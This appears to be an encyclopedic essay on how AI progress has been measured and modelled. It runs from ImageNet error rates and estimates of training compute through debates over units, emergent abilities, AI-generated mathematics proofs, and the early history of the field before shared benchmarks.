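# Measuring and modelling the history of progress in artificial intelligence

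## What does it mean to model the history of AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as recognising objects, translating or writing programs. Researchers have published results from such systems since the 1950s, and these results, arranged by date, form a history of progress. Many current arguments about jobs and safety depend on beliefs about how fast that progress has been. Modelling the history means stating explicitly, preferably in numbers, how abilities grew and what made them grow, so that other people can check the account against data and perhaps find it wrong.

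### The vocabulary, from one benchmark

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, supplies most of the words. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, described how they ran it. The *task* was to name an object in a photograph. The *dataset* held about 1.2 million training photographs, each with a label from a list of 1,000 categories, and 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers kept back. The *metric*, or scoring rule, had to deal with an awkward fact: a photograph with the label "strawberry" might also show an apple. So the organisers let each system make five guesses and counted it right if any guess matched. For $N$ test photographs, with correct labels $C_i$ and guesses $c_{i1},\dots,c_{i5}$, the "top-5 error" is

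$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij},C_i),$$

where $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems, is a *benchmark*. The best result that anyone has reported on it up to a given date is the *state of the art*.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
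| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The last two figures come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). AlexNet was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that are adjusted by training on examples. It beat the 2012 runner-up by almost ten percentage points, and by 2014 all the top contestants used the same approach. The organisers retired the contest in 2017, with so little error left. Human performance is only a rough yardstick here, since one person who practised on 500 images had an error rate of 5.1%, while another who practised on 100 had a rate of 12.0%.

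The contest scored what a system could do, but not the resources used to build it. The usual measure of those resources is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Companies often do not publish it. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives two main ways to work it out. The first multiplies chip time by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed reached in training. For the image model ImageGPT, this comes to 2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion operations per second × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second counts operations directly. For most language models, the total is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of training examples × the number of passes through them. The margin of error is a factor of three either way when a developer reports the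 details, and a factor of about 31 when Epoch AI has to guess the hardware and training time, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4.

A *frontier model* is one that ranks among the most capable at its release. Capability is hard to rank, so Epoch AI ranks models by training compute instead. In April 2025 it counted the top five models at release as frontier models; by July 2026 it counted the top ten. Changing the definition this way can change the shape of a chart of frontier progress even if the models stay the same.

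### Evaluation, trend and causal model

People who say that they measure AI progress may be doing any of three quite different things.

Researchers measuring AI may be evaluating a single system at one point in time. GoogLeNet's error in the 2014 ImageNet competition was 6.66%. To see how much that figure depended on which photographs were in the test set, Russakovsky and colleagues redrew the set at random thousands of times. They found a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92%, entirely below the runner-up's 7.32%. This establishes that GoogLeNet won, but it doesn't show how fast AI was improving.

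Describing a trend takes dated results and a curve. The winning error fell 4.2-fold in the four years to 2014. If it had kept falling at that rate, the error $t$ years after 2010 would be $28.2\% \times 4.2^{-t/4}$, which halves about every 1.9 years. Although it is based on just two points, this curve gives 2.3% for 2017, almost exactly what SENet achieved. The match is partly luck, since the same curve gives 4.7% for 2015, when ResNet reached 3.57%. The trend also cannot continue forever, because Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on about 0.3% of the test photographs they inspected, and the curve predicts a lower error than that by 2023. Analysts now try to guard against lucky fits. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for example, fitted several candidate curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted held-back results.

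A causal model has to say what would have happened if one of the inputs had been different, and a good curve is no help with that. The same contest contains a small example. In its object-detection event, where systems had to find every object in an image, the winning score (mean average precision, out of 100) rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014. But the organisers had enlarged the training set in the meantime, and they had begun to admit entries that used outside data. Russakovsky and colleagues compared entries that differed in only one respect. Their figures can be strung together into a path from one winner to the next:

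| Entry and training data | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam team's 2013 method, 2013 data | 22.6 | |
| Same method, larger 2014 data | 26.3 | 3.7 |
| Amsterdam team's 2014 method, same data | 32.0 | 5.7 |
| Same method, plus images from the classification event | 35.4 | 3.4 |
| GoogLeNet, also with classification images | 43.9 | 8.5 |

They concluded that the rise came from better algorithms as well as more data. That seems right, but the largest step is the least informative because it compares two teams that may have differed in design, computing power and much else. The value of data also depended on the method that used it. The extra classification images added 1.3 points to one team's 2013 system and 3.4 to the Amsterdam team's 2014 system. This dependence eventually complicates any attempt to divide credit between causes.

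### Brundage's proposal

In 2015 there was very little causal work on AI as a whole. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, wrote that people were arguing about mass unemployment and runaway machine intelligence from models of progress that they never wrote down. He found that existing evaluation work measured an agent or a capability at one moment and left out how the field had got there. It also aimed to spur progress on particular benchmarks, without explaining how different benchmarks fit together or what drove scores on them. Forecasters mostly asked when "human-level AI" would arrive, which was a poor target because machines already far exceeded people at some tasks and jobs could change long before machines matched people at the rest. Brundage was encouraged by research on technology forecasting in general, where quantitative forecasts had tended to beat qualitative ones. In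 AI, explicit models had tended to beat intuition.

Brundage's first requirement was to state the resources a system uses. The best vision system that runs on an ordinary consumer computer and the best that runs on the world's largest cluster are both "the state of the art", for different purposes. He therefore preferred to speak of "states of the art", each with its hardware, data and human help made explicit. Later ImageNet results illustrate this. According to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021), the best model of 2021 put the right label first for 90.2% of images, against 56% for AlexNet, but it needed 1,040 billion operations per image, compared with AlexNet's 1.42 billion. Among models using roughly as many operations as AlexNet, the best figure was 79.1%, or 81.5% with extra training data.

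Brundage then argued in words for four links between hardware and software, but symbols make their structure easier to see. Let $H$ be the available hardware speed, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $R$ the research effort.

1. Faster hardware raises the level of performance that a given algorithm can reach, for instance by allowing larger neural networks and more training data: $P=f(A,H)$ rises with $H$.
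2. Better software lets developers use more hardware at once, by splitting the work across many machines. Only a share $u(A)$ of a large cluster does useful work, so $H$ in the first formula becomes $u(A)\,H$.
3. Either one can make a system quicker at the same level of proficiency. If a task takes $W(A)$ operations, the time needed is $W(A)/(u(A)\,H)$.
4. Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and so find better algorithms sooner: $dA/dt=g(R,H)$.

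The link through experiments makes it hardest to split the credit between hardware and algorithms. An algorithm that researchers found because they had the hardware to run a thousand trials will count as a software gain, even though the discovery depended on hardware. Brundage cited one estimate of the split, Katja Grace's 2013 finding that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware in several domains, but he treated the size and form of all four links as open questions.

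Brundage's scheme accounts for human input in two ways. First, people tune systems, and a result that took less tuning represents more progress, other things being equal. His example was DeepMind's DQN program, which learned a wide range of Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game. Likewise, a system that a non-expert can apply is an advance on one that needs a graduate student. Second, people invent the algorithms, so a model of progress needs some measure of research effort. Brundage suggested quality-adjusted research years, and noted that researchers studying clean energy had used funding as a proxy.

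Finally, Brundage addressed how subfields relate. He borrowed a hierarchy from the psychology of human intelligence, with single tasks at the bottom, abilities such as perception or language in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. An impressive language system and a separate impressive vision system are not equivalent to a worker whose job requires both skills. He proposed to represent this with interaction terms, which are positive where abilities reinforce each other within one system and negative where combining them reduces performance. The proposal is better read as a specification than as a model, because it has no fitted equation and makes no forecast, and much of it required data that nobody had yet gathered.

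### From a notebook to standing groups

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, opened a public notebook of AI results because, it said, there was no good single place to look up the state of the art. In the notebook, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) sorted the material into problems (such as image classification), metrics for each problem and dated measurements on each metric. They merged earlier collections, including Grace's and one by Brundage and Jack Clark, and stopped updating the notebook after 2017. When several versions of a paper reported the same score, they used the first version's date, though they said they had not checked this for roughly their first hundred entries. Each measurement was a particular team's score at a particular time, which is enough to draw a trend, but a causal model would also need the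 inputs.

By 2020 researchers had also measured some inputs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet's performance had fallen 44-fold in seven years. In the same year, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) made a first attempt to set priorities for the field in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of all the answers and then rate them. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 answered and 12 gave ratings from 1 to 5. The experts rated how to validate forecasts as the most important question, at 4.62. "How can we model AI progress?" scored 3.76 for importance and 3.21 for feasibility, below the average on both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still kept it on the agenda, credited Brundage and asked for models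 with several inputs, of which they knew few examples.

With only a dozen raters, these scores are weak evidence of anything beyond the views of a small community. Only two participants rated item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together, and they gave it a middling 3.0 for importance. Five years later, however, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to put model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one numerical scale.

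Permanent organisations now do most of this work. Epoch AI, founded in 2021, keeps records of more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950 and publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Some of the measuring now happens inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can read the conclusions but cannot reproduce the analysis. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public indicators: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how computing power is used. The first indicator tracks a change that would alter Brundage's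 scheme, which treated human researchers as the source of better algorithms for the foreseeable future. Once AI does part of the research, $R$ depends on $A$, and progress in AI contributes to further progress.

### Who uses the results

Forecasters mainly need a trend and a range for its slope that reflects their uncertainty, because small differences in slope compound. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a hypothetical case that its author thought unlikely, in which AI's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete, measured in skilled human working time) starts at 87 hours and doubles every month. After seven months it reaches 11,136 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If it doubled every four months instead, it would reach about 290 hours.

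Economists need to know what a business would buy, which a record score does not measure. Brundage listed factors their models should add: the price of the system, the expert labour needed to adapt it to each new setting, the cost of robot parts and customers' willingness to deal with a machine. Worst cases also matter, because a system that almost always beats people may be unsellable if it occasionally fails in a way no person would. Many jobs also combine tasks, as when a waiter both carries food and talks to customers, so the difficulty of combining abilities can matter more to economists than progress in any one of them.

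Safety policy depends on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and tie decisions about development or release to tests for them. An average trend across benchmarks is of limited use for this, because developers need to know whether a particular model will cross a threshold, preferably before they finish building it. They also need a measure that rival companies can share.

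In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his argument and calls loss a good candidate for one such metric. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with the same loss could fall on opposite sides of a safety threshold.

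## What should count as progress, and in what units?

OpenAI proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure, and Anthropic objected because the two companies disagreed about what a better model is better at. Anyone who charts AI progress has to answer that question to label the vertical axis. The label also sets the unit, which can make a steady trend look like it is accelerating or slowing.

### Go programs and five definitions

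DeepMind's board-game programs show how the usual definitions of progress differ. AlphaGo Master won 60 straight online games of Go against professionals, which is progress as higher performance. AlphaGo Zero played better than the earliest version, AlphaGo Fan, with less computing power and without learning from human games, which is progress as greater efficiency and less reliance on people. AlphaZero then mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, which is progress as wider generality. A better understanding of Go or machine learning would be a separate kind of progress, and some people think it is the only kind that counts in a science.

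These definitions can rank the same systems differently. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) plotted the Go programs by playing strength, computation and reliance on human players. AlphaZero did not offer one of the best trade-offs on these measures, but they still called it a breakthrough because it could play several games.

Measurement cannot settle which definition of progress is right, because "progress" is a normative word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) explains that, unlike "change" or "development", it implies that a later stage is better by some standard. The entry also separates a definition of progress from its indicators. Citation counts measure a publication's influence on other scientists, but the publication may have led them in the wrong direction. Benchmark scores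 are also indicators, and anyone using them has to specify what they indicate.

### Skill at a task and the ability to learn it

In 2017 José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who also worked on the Go analysis, distinguished task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation. Task-oriented evaluators test how well a system does a specified task, using human judges, benchmarks or head-to-head games. Ability-oriented evaluators try to estimate a trait that would explain results across many tasks, including untested ones, much as psychologists infer verbal ability from assorted questions. ImageNet was task-oriented. From its last winner's error rate of 2.25%, a buyer could estimate how well the system would classify similar photographs but could infer very little about its performance on X-rays.

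*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) observed that task-oriented evaluation is far more common than ability-oriented evaluation. Abilities are harder to evaluate because someone must first decide what they are. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a recent attempt that rates each test question's demands on 18 dimensions and uses the ratings to build a profile of a language model's capabilities. The ratings also help show whether a benchmark tests what its designers intended.

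Any measure of generality depends on someone's choice of which tasks matter and how much weight to give each. A system that does well on only a narrow set of tasks isn't general, but weighting all possible tasks equally wouldn't distinguish between systems, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that every method then does equally well on average.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, attacked task scores from another side in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can buy skill at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data, so he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula has roughly this form:

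$$\text{intelligence}\;\propto\;\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right].$$

Priors are the knowledge built into a system at the outset, experience is the set of examples it learns from, and generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from those examples. Suppose two systems with negligible priors both reach 90% on a new kind of puzzle, one after 1,000 examples and the other after a million. They would tie in a benchmark table, but the first would score a thousand times higher on Chollet's ratio.

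Venkatasubramanian and colleagues objected that Chollet had given no usable way to measure generalisation difficulty, and that his own test, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, scores each answer only as right or wrong. They proposed a computable substitute, but it works only for tasks that a system solves by writing programs in a special language. Historians of AI also cannot calculate the denominator for most of the important models of recent years, because companies seldom disclose their training data in full.

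### Solving problems and understanding them

Philosophers have had a similar debate about progress in science as a whole. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* compares four accounts. In one, due to Karl Popper and Ilkka Niiniluoto, science progresses when its theories come closer to the truth. The other three are more directly relevant to AI.

Larry Laudan argues that science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, as judged from within a research tradition. Niels Bohr's model of the atom was an advance on Ernest Rutherford's on this account because it explained why hydrogen emits light only at certain wavelengths. Alexander Bird argues that science progresses when scientists gain knowledge, which means they must come to believe something true and have good evidence for it. On the understanding-based account, science progresses when people become better able to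 explain phenomena correctly and predict them reliably.

AI researchers mostly work as if Laudan were right that progress means solving problems. Scantamburlo, Cortés and Schacht (2020), in *Progressing Towards Responsible AI*, adopt his view explicitly and note that in machine learning, problem-solving effectiveness is usually measured by errors on unseen data. They argue that the list of problems should be widened to include fairness, privacy and transparency. Bird's objection to Laudan also applies to AI. The medieval scholar Nicole d'Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and a theory that explained this would have "solved" a problem that did not exist. A vision system that learned to reproduce ImageNet's labelling errors would likewise score higher without recognising images any better.

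A machine-checked proof that no human can follow shows how the three accounts of progress differ. It solves a problem, and it arguably adds to knowledge, since mathematicians can believe the theorem on excellent grounds, but it may add nothing to anyone's understanding.

What should count as progress in mathematics came into dispute in September 2026. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accepted that language models can now solve major outstanding problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and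 that companies which treat open problems as a benchmark may damage mathematics. They wrote that a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that mathematicians then spent years simplifying it and connecting it to other work, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". His example, which doesn't involve AI, is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a deep statement about whole numbers. Cohn says that even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because the wider community hasn't been able to understand it.

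Other mathematicians disagreed about the goal itself. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who value understanding as a means to solving problems to those who value problems as a means to understanding. Gowers did not want to tell a large fraction of the profession, himself included, that its temperament was wrong. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that standards of understanding have always shifted. No individual can fully absorb the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, and mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested. The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, agreed with the medallists about understanding but pointed out that universities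 had rewarded the production of papers for decades.

Nobody in this dispute denies that machines have become much better at proving theorems, so a dated list of AI proofs is still evidence of what AI can do. But the list shouldn't be titled "progress in mathematics", because a solved problem no longer implies a new human insight. That inference was safe when the solver was a person who needed the insight to solve the problem.

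Gowers's own research raises the same question about AI as a science. His group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by working out how humans do it. Large language models now succeed without any of those insights, and he writes that one of the main motivations for the group's work has disappeared. Automated theorem proving has advanced greatly in performance, but it is hard to say how much it has advanced in understanding.

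### Performance and cost on the same chart

Cohn's "technical debt" fits the accounting that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed eight years earlier. In tallying what an AI system requires, they included the work it leaves for later researchers, along with more familiar items. For example, an unreadable proof that took little effort to produce can take later researchers a great deal of effort to understand.

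Their framework starts with performance, $\psi$, which can be a single score or several. To this it adds eight resources: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation (hands-on work by people), computation, network facilities and time. Write $r_x$ for the amount of resource $x$. If benefits and costs can be separated, the value of a system to a particular user is

$$U = B(\psi)-\sum_x C_x(r_x),$$

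where $B$ is the benefit of the performance and $C_x$ the cost of each resource. Users differ in both, so there is often no single $U$ to maximise. What remains is the *Pareto front*, the set of systems that no rival matches on every dimension and beats on at least one.

Suppose system A answers 90% of questions correctly and costs $100 per hundred questions, while system B answers 88% correctly and costs $1. If a correct answer is worth $w$ dollars to a user, A yields $90w-100$ and B yields $88w-1$, so A is the better choice only when $2w>99$, or when each correct answer is worth more than $49.50. A law firm might well value answers that highly, but a shop that labels product photographs wouldn't. If A came out first, B's release wouldn't change a chart of state-of-the-art accuracy, because 88 is less than 90, even though B makes the technology affordable to thousands of new users.

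Spending more can sometimes raise accuracy. If the questions are yes-or-no and B's mistakes are independent, a majority vote over three runs of B would be right $0.88^3+3(0.88^2)(0.12)=96\%$ of the time for $3, which is more accurate than A and costs less. Real systems tend to repeat their mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller, but one score at one price still understates what B can do. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers report the whole region a method can cover as its settings change.

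A user can sometimes reach a point between two systems on the chart by splitting questions between them. Sending half to A and half to B gets 89% for $50.50, halfway along the line that joins them. But if each system first needs its own expensive training, the user has to pay for both, and the front becomes a staircase instead of a line.

The ranking also depends on the number of users. Some early speech recognisers needed hours of adjustment for each customer, while later ones worked for everybody from the start. Total cost is $C+\sum_j C^j$, the cost of building the system plus the cost of each application $j$. A recogniser that costs $5 million to build and $1 per user becomes cheaper overall than one that costs $1 million and $10 per user at about 444,000 users, so a more general system can justify a higher building cost if enough people use it. The sum can also leave out burdens on people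 who didn't choose the system. Automated call centres saved companies money but wasted customers' time and tried their patience, so they were not an improvement for everyone.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues counted three kinds of event as progress. A new system can push the front outwards in a region that real users care about. A system slightly behind the front can also count as progress by making trade-offs easier to adjust, or by using a radically different approach that might matter if the leading one stalls.

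Anyone who wants to redraw the history of AI as a moving front will have to guess many of the values, because published data are incomplete. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked at published accounts of 20 systems that play Atari games. None reported the hardware, and most gave only partial information about computation, so they had to estimate running times from follow-up papers and similar methods.

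### One history, three shapes

The choice between A and B counted every percentage point equally, which was reasonable because the user was buying correct answers. It is less reasonable when the score is meant to measure ability. Going from 98% to 99% means eliminating half of the remaining errors, which usually takes more improvement than going from 50% to 51%.

A common alternative is *log-odds*. If a system gets a fraction $p$ of questions right, its odds of a correct answer are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. An accuracy of 50% gives 0, 73% gives 1 and 88% gives 2. The table shows an invented system that gains exactly one unit of log-odds a year.

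| Year | Log-odds | Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 26.9% | 46% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 11.9% | 56% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 4.7% | 60% |

The same four test results can correctly be described as showing steady, slowing or accelerating progress, depending on the measure. Log-odds rise steadily, accuracy rises by less each year, and the share of remaining errors eliminated each year grows.

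Whether 2012 saw the largest single advance in the ImageNet contest, as is often said, depends on the unit. The winning accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points that year, when AlexNet won, more than in any other year of the contest. In log-odds, however, the 2012 gain was 0.57, smaller than the gains of 0.61 in 2014 and 0.66 in 2015.

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. On an *ordinal* scale only the order counts, as with finishing places in a race, so any conversion that preserves the order keeps all the information. On an *interval* scale equal gaps mean equal differences. In Celsius, the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°. A *ratio* scale, such as length, money or temperature in kelvins, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

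The claim that one model is better than another requires only an ordinal scale. The claim that progress is accelerating requires an interval scale because it compares gaps, and the claim that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale. Accuracy is a ratio scale for the share of questions answered correctly, but people can easily mistake it for a ratio scale for ability.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

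The most prominent dispute over units concerned sudden jumps in performance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near zero or chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities do appear this way, forecasters have little warning of them.

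In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring rule can create the leap. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols and a model gets each one right independently with probability $p$. If the examiner accepts only a perfect answer, the expected score is $p^{10}$. If the examiner counts wrong symbols instead, the expected number is $10(1-p)$.

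| Chance of getting each symbol right | Perfect answers | Average wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

The last column falls by one at every step. The middle column seems to show no progress and then a breakthrough, and on a test of 100 questions the first two rows would probably both show zero.

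They tested this explanation on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict rule but used many more test questions, the small models scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric. They did not conclude that language models can never gain an ability suddenly.

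Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, answered that the strict rule, which gives no partial credit, is the right one for many tasks. Someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and 37 is of no use to them. This is a fair reply about usefulness, but it doesn't refute the statistical point. The user does experience a jump, though a forecaster who tracks the smoother measure might have predicted it.

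*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of several sizes by pretraining loss instead of by size. On certain tests of knowledge and mathematics, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then began to climb, even under continuous scoring rules. The choice of metric therefore explains many of the reported leaps, probably most of those in BIG-Bench, but some thresholds remain under continuous scoring.

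The argument was about model size, but it applies equally to progress over time. If $p$ in the table rose by 0.1 a year, the share of perfect answers would go from 0.1% to 2.8% in the first two years and then to 100% in the next three.

### The case against any natural unit

Accuracy distorts progress, and strict scoring distorts it more. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of the current alternatives is a better scale. He separates two inferences, one from the score to what the test measures and one from that to what people care about. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better. Both inferences preserve the ranking even if the links are loose, but they preserve the sizes of the gaps only if each link is nearly a law.

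Head-to-head contests come closest to measuring ability in meaningful units. In the model behind chess ratings, each player has a strength $s$, and player 1 beats player 2 with probability $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against any opponent, so strength is on a ratio scale. In chess, being good is almost the same as winning. The model can also treat a benchmark question as an opponent, which is roughly how capability scores work, but strength then means strength at answering benchmark questions. Mathematical or programming ability could be any increasing function of that strength.

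Pretraining loss also has a precise unit. Lewis compares it to reaction time, which psychologists can measure exactly and which correlates weakly with intelligence, though someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. Time horizons are measured in minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain from that single update would exceed all the progress AI had made from its beginnings to Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm of the time horizon avoids this absurd result, but it also turns the well-known exponential trend into a straight line.

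Lewis still thinks some scales are better than others. People can often roughly rank intervals they can't measure. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Early thermometers also disagreed, because mercury and alcohol expand differently, until physicists developed a theory of heat and could work out which readings to correct. AI has no such theory yet. For now, Lewis finds economic measures the least bad, since the unit of economic value is money. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends checking the units before reading a trend, tracking specific milestones, comparing sample outputs side by side, and looking at what people will pay, even though such data arrive late.

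### What survives a change of scale

Let $C(t)$ be any series of scores that rises continuously over time. There is always an order-preserving conversion $g$ that turns it into a straight line, namely the inverse of $C$, and another that turns it into an exponential. If capability is only ordinal, the overall curvature of a single series therefore carries no information about AI, yet most arguments about acceleration are about curvature.

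Much trend analysis does not need a performance scale with equal intervals. If a closed model reaches 73% on a benchmark in January and an open one reaches it in September, the lag is eight months whether the axis shows accuracy, log-odds or any other measure that preserves order. Measuring the fall in computation needed for a fixed level of performance does not require such a scale either. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by holding performance fixed and measuring operations, which have a true zero. The figure applies only to that level of performance, and the computation needed for other levels may have fallen faster or more slowly.

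Sudden changes of pace are less sensitive to the choice of unit than gradual ones. The slope on the converted scale is $g'(C)\,C'(t)$. Because $C$ is the same just before and just after a sudden break, $g'(C)$ cancels, and the ratio of the two slopes is the same under every smooth conversion. If the rate of progress doubles overnight in log-odds, it also doubles in accuracy.

In practice this protection is weak. Suppose a system gains one unit of log-odds in the first year, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 73.1%, and two units in the second, which raises it to 95.3%. The pace in log-odds has doubled, but an annual chart of accuracy shows a slight slowdown, from a gain of 23.1 points to one of 22.2, because a year is long enough for the system to reach a range where each unit of log-odds adds much less accuracy. The rule also assumes that the scale is smooth at the moment of the break.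 Lewis suspects it wasn't in 2024, when two leading measures appeared to speed up as new tests of reasoning came into use alongside models built for reasoning.

| Claim | What it requires | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A | Order | Yes |
| Open models trail closed ones by eight months | Order and dates | Yes |
| The cost of a fixed score fell 44-fold | A fixed level and a unit of cost | Yes, for that level |
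| The pace doubled at a particular date | A smooth scale and frequent data | Only close to that date |
| Progress has sped up over ten years | Equal intervals | Only on the stated scale |
| This model is twice as capable | Equal intervals and a true zero | No |

All of these claims still require the test to track the ability in question, which no choice of unit can guarantee.

Forecasting offers a partial way to choose between units, since a scale on which past trends were straight can be judged by how well extending the line predicts later results. Suppose the invented system's record ended at year 2, with a score of 88.1%. Extending a straight line in accuracy gives 107% for year 3, which is impossible, so that scale can be ruled out. A straight line in log-odds gives 95.3%, and removing the same average share of errors each year gives 94.2%. On a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error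 alone has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so one more result could hardly settle which of those two predictions is better. By year 7 the predicted error rates are 0.09% and 0.33%, which differ more than threefold, but both are so low that a few mistakes in the answer key could hide the difference.

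## Where does the historical record come from, and what does it leave out?

Measuring progress on a scale requires dated scores, and there were very few for most of AI's first three decades. Comparable results became common only after the mid-1980s, when an American funding agency began to insist on them. Historians of AI therefore have little data from before about 1990 and a great deal from after 2013. The people who produced most of this data were trying to win contests or publish papers, not to document progress.

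### Before shared tests

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the early period from archives and 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives. The founders of the field disagreed about what they were trying to build. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to imitate human problem-solving, John McCarthy wanted machines that reasoned by formal logic, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks loosely modelled on neurons. A result that impressed one camp meant little to the others. Computers were also too weak for realistic problems, so researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They hoped that the methods would scale up, but the methods rarely did.

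Funders didn't demand numbers either. The most important funder, the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 with few conditions. According to a DARPA-commissioned history that Koch and Peterson cite, programme managers in the 1980s often could not assess the work they were paying for, and judged it partly by how nervous a speaker looked in front of the other grant-holders.

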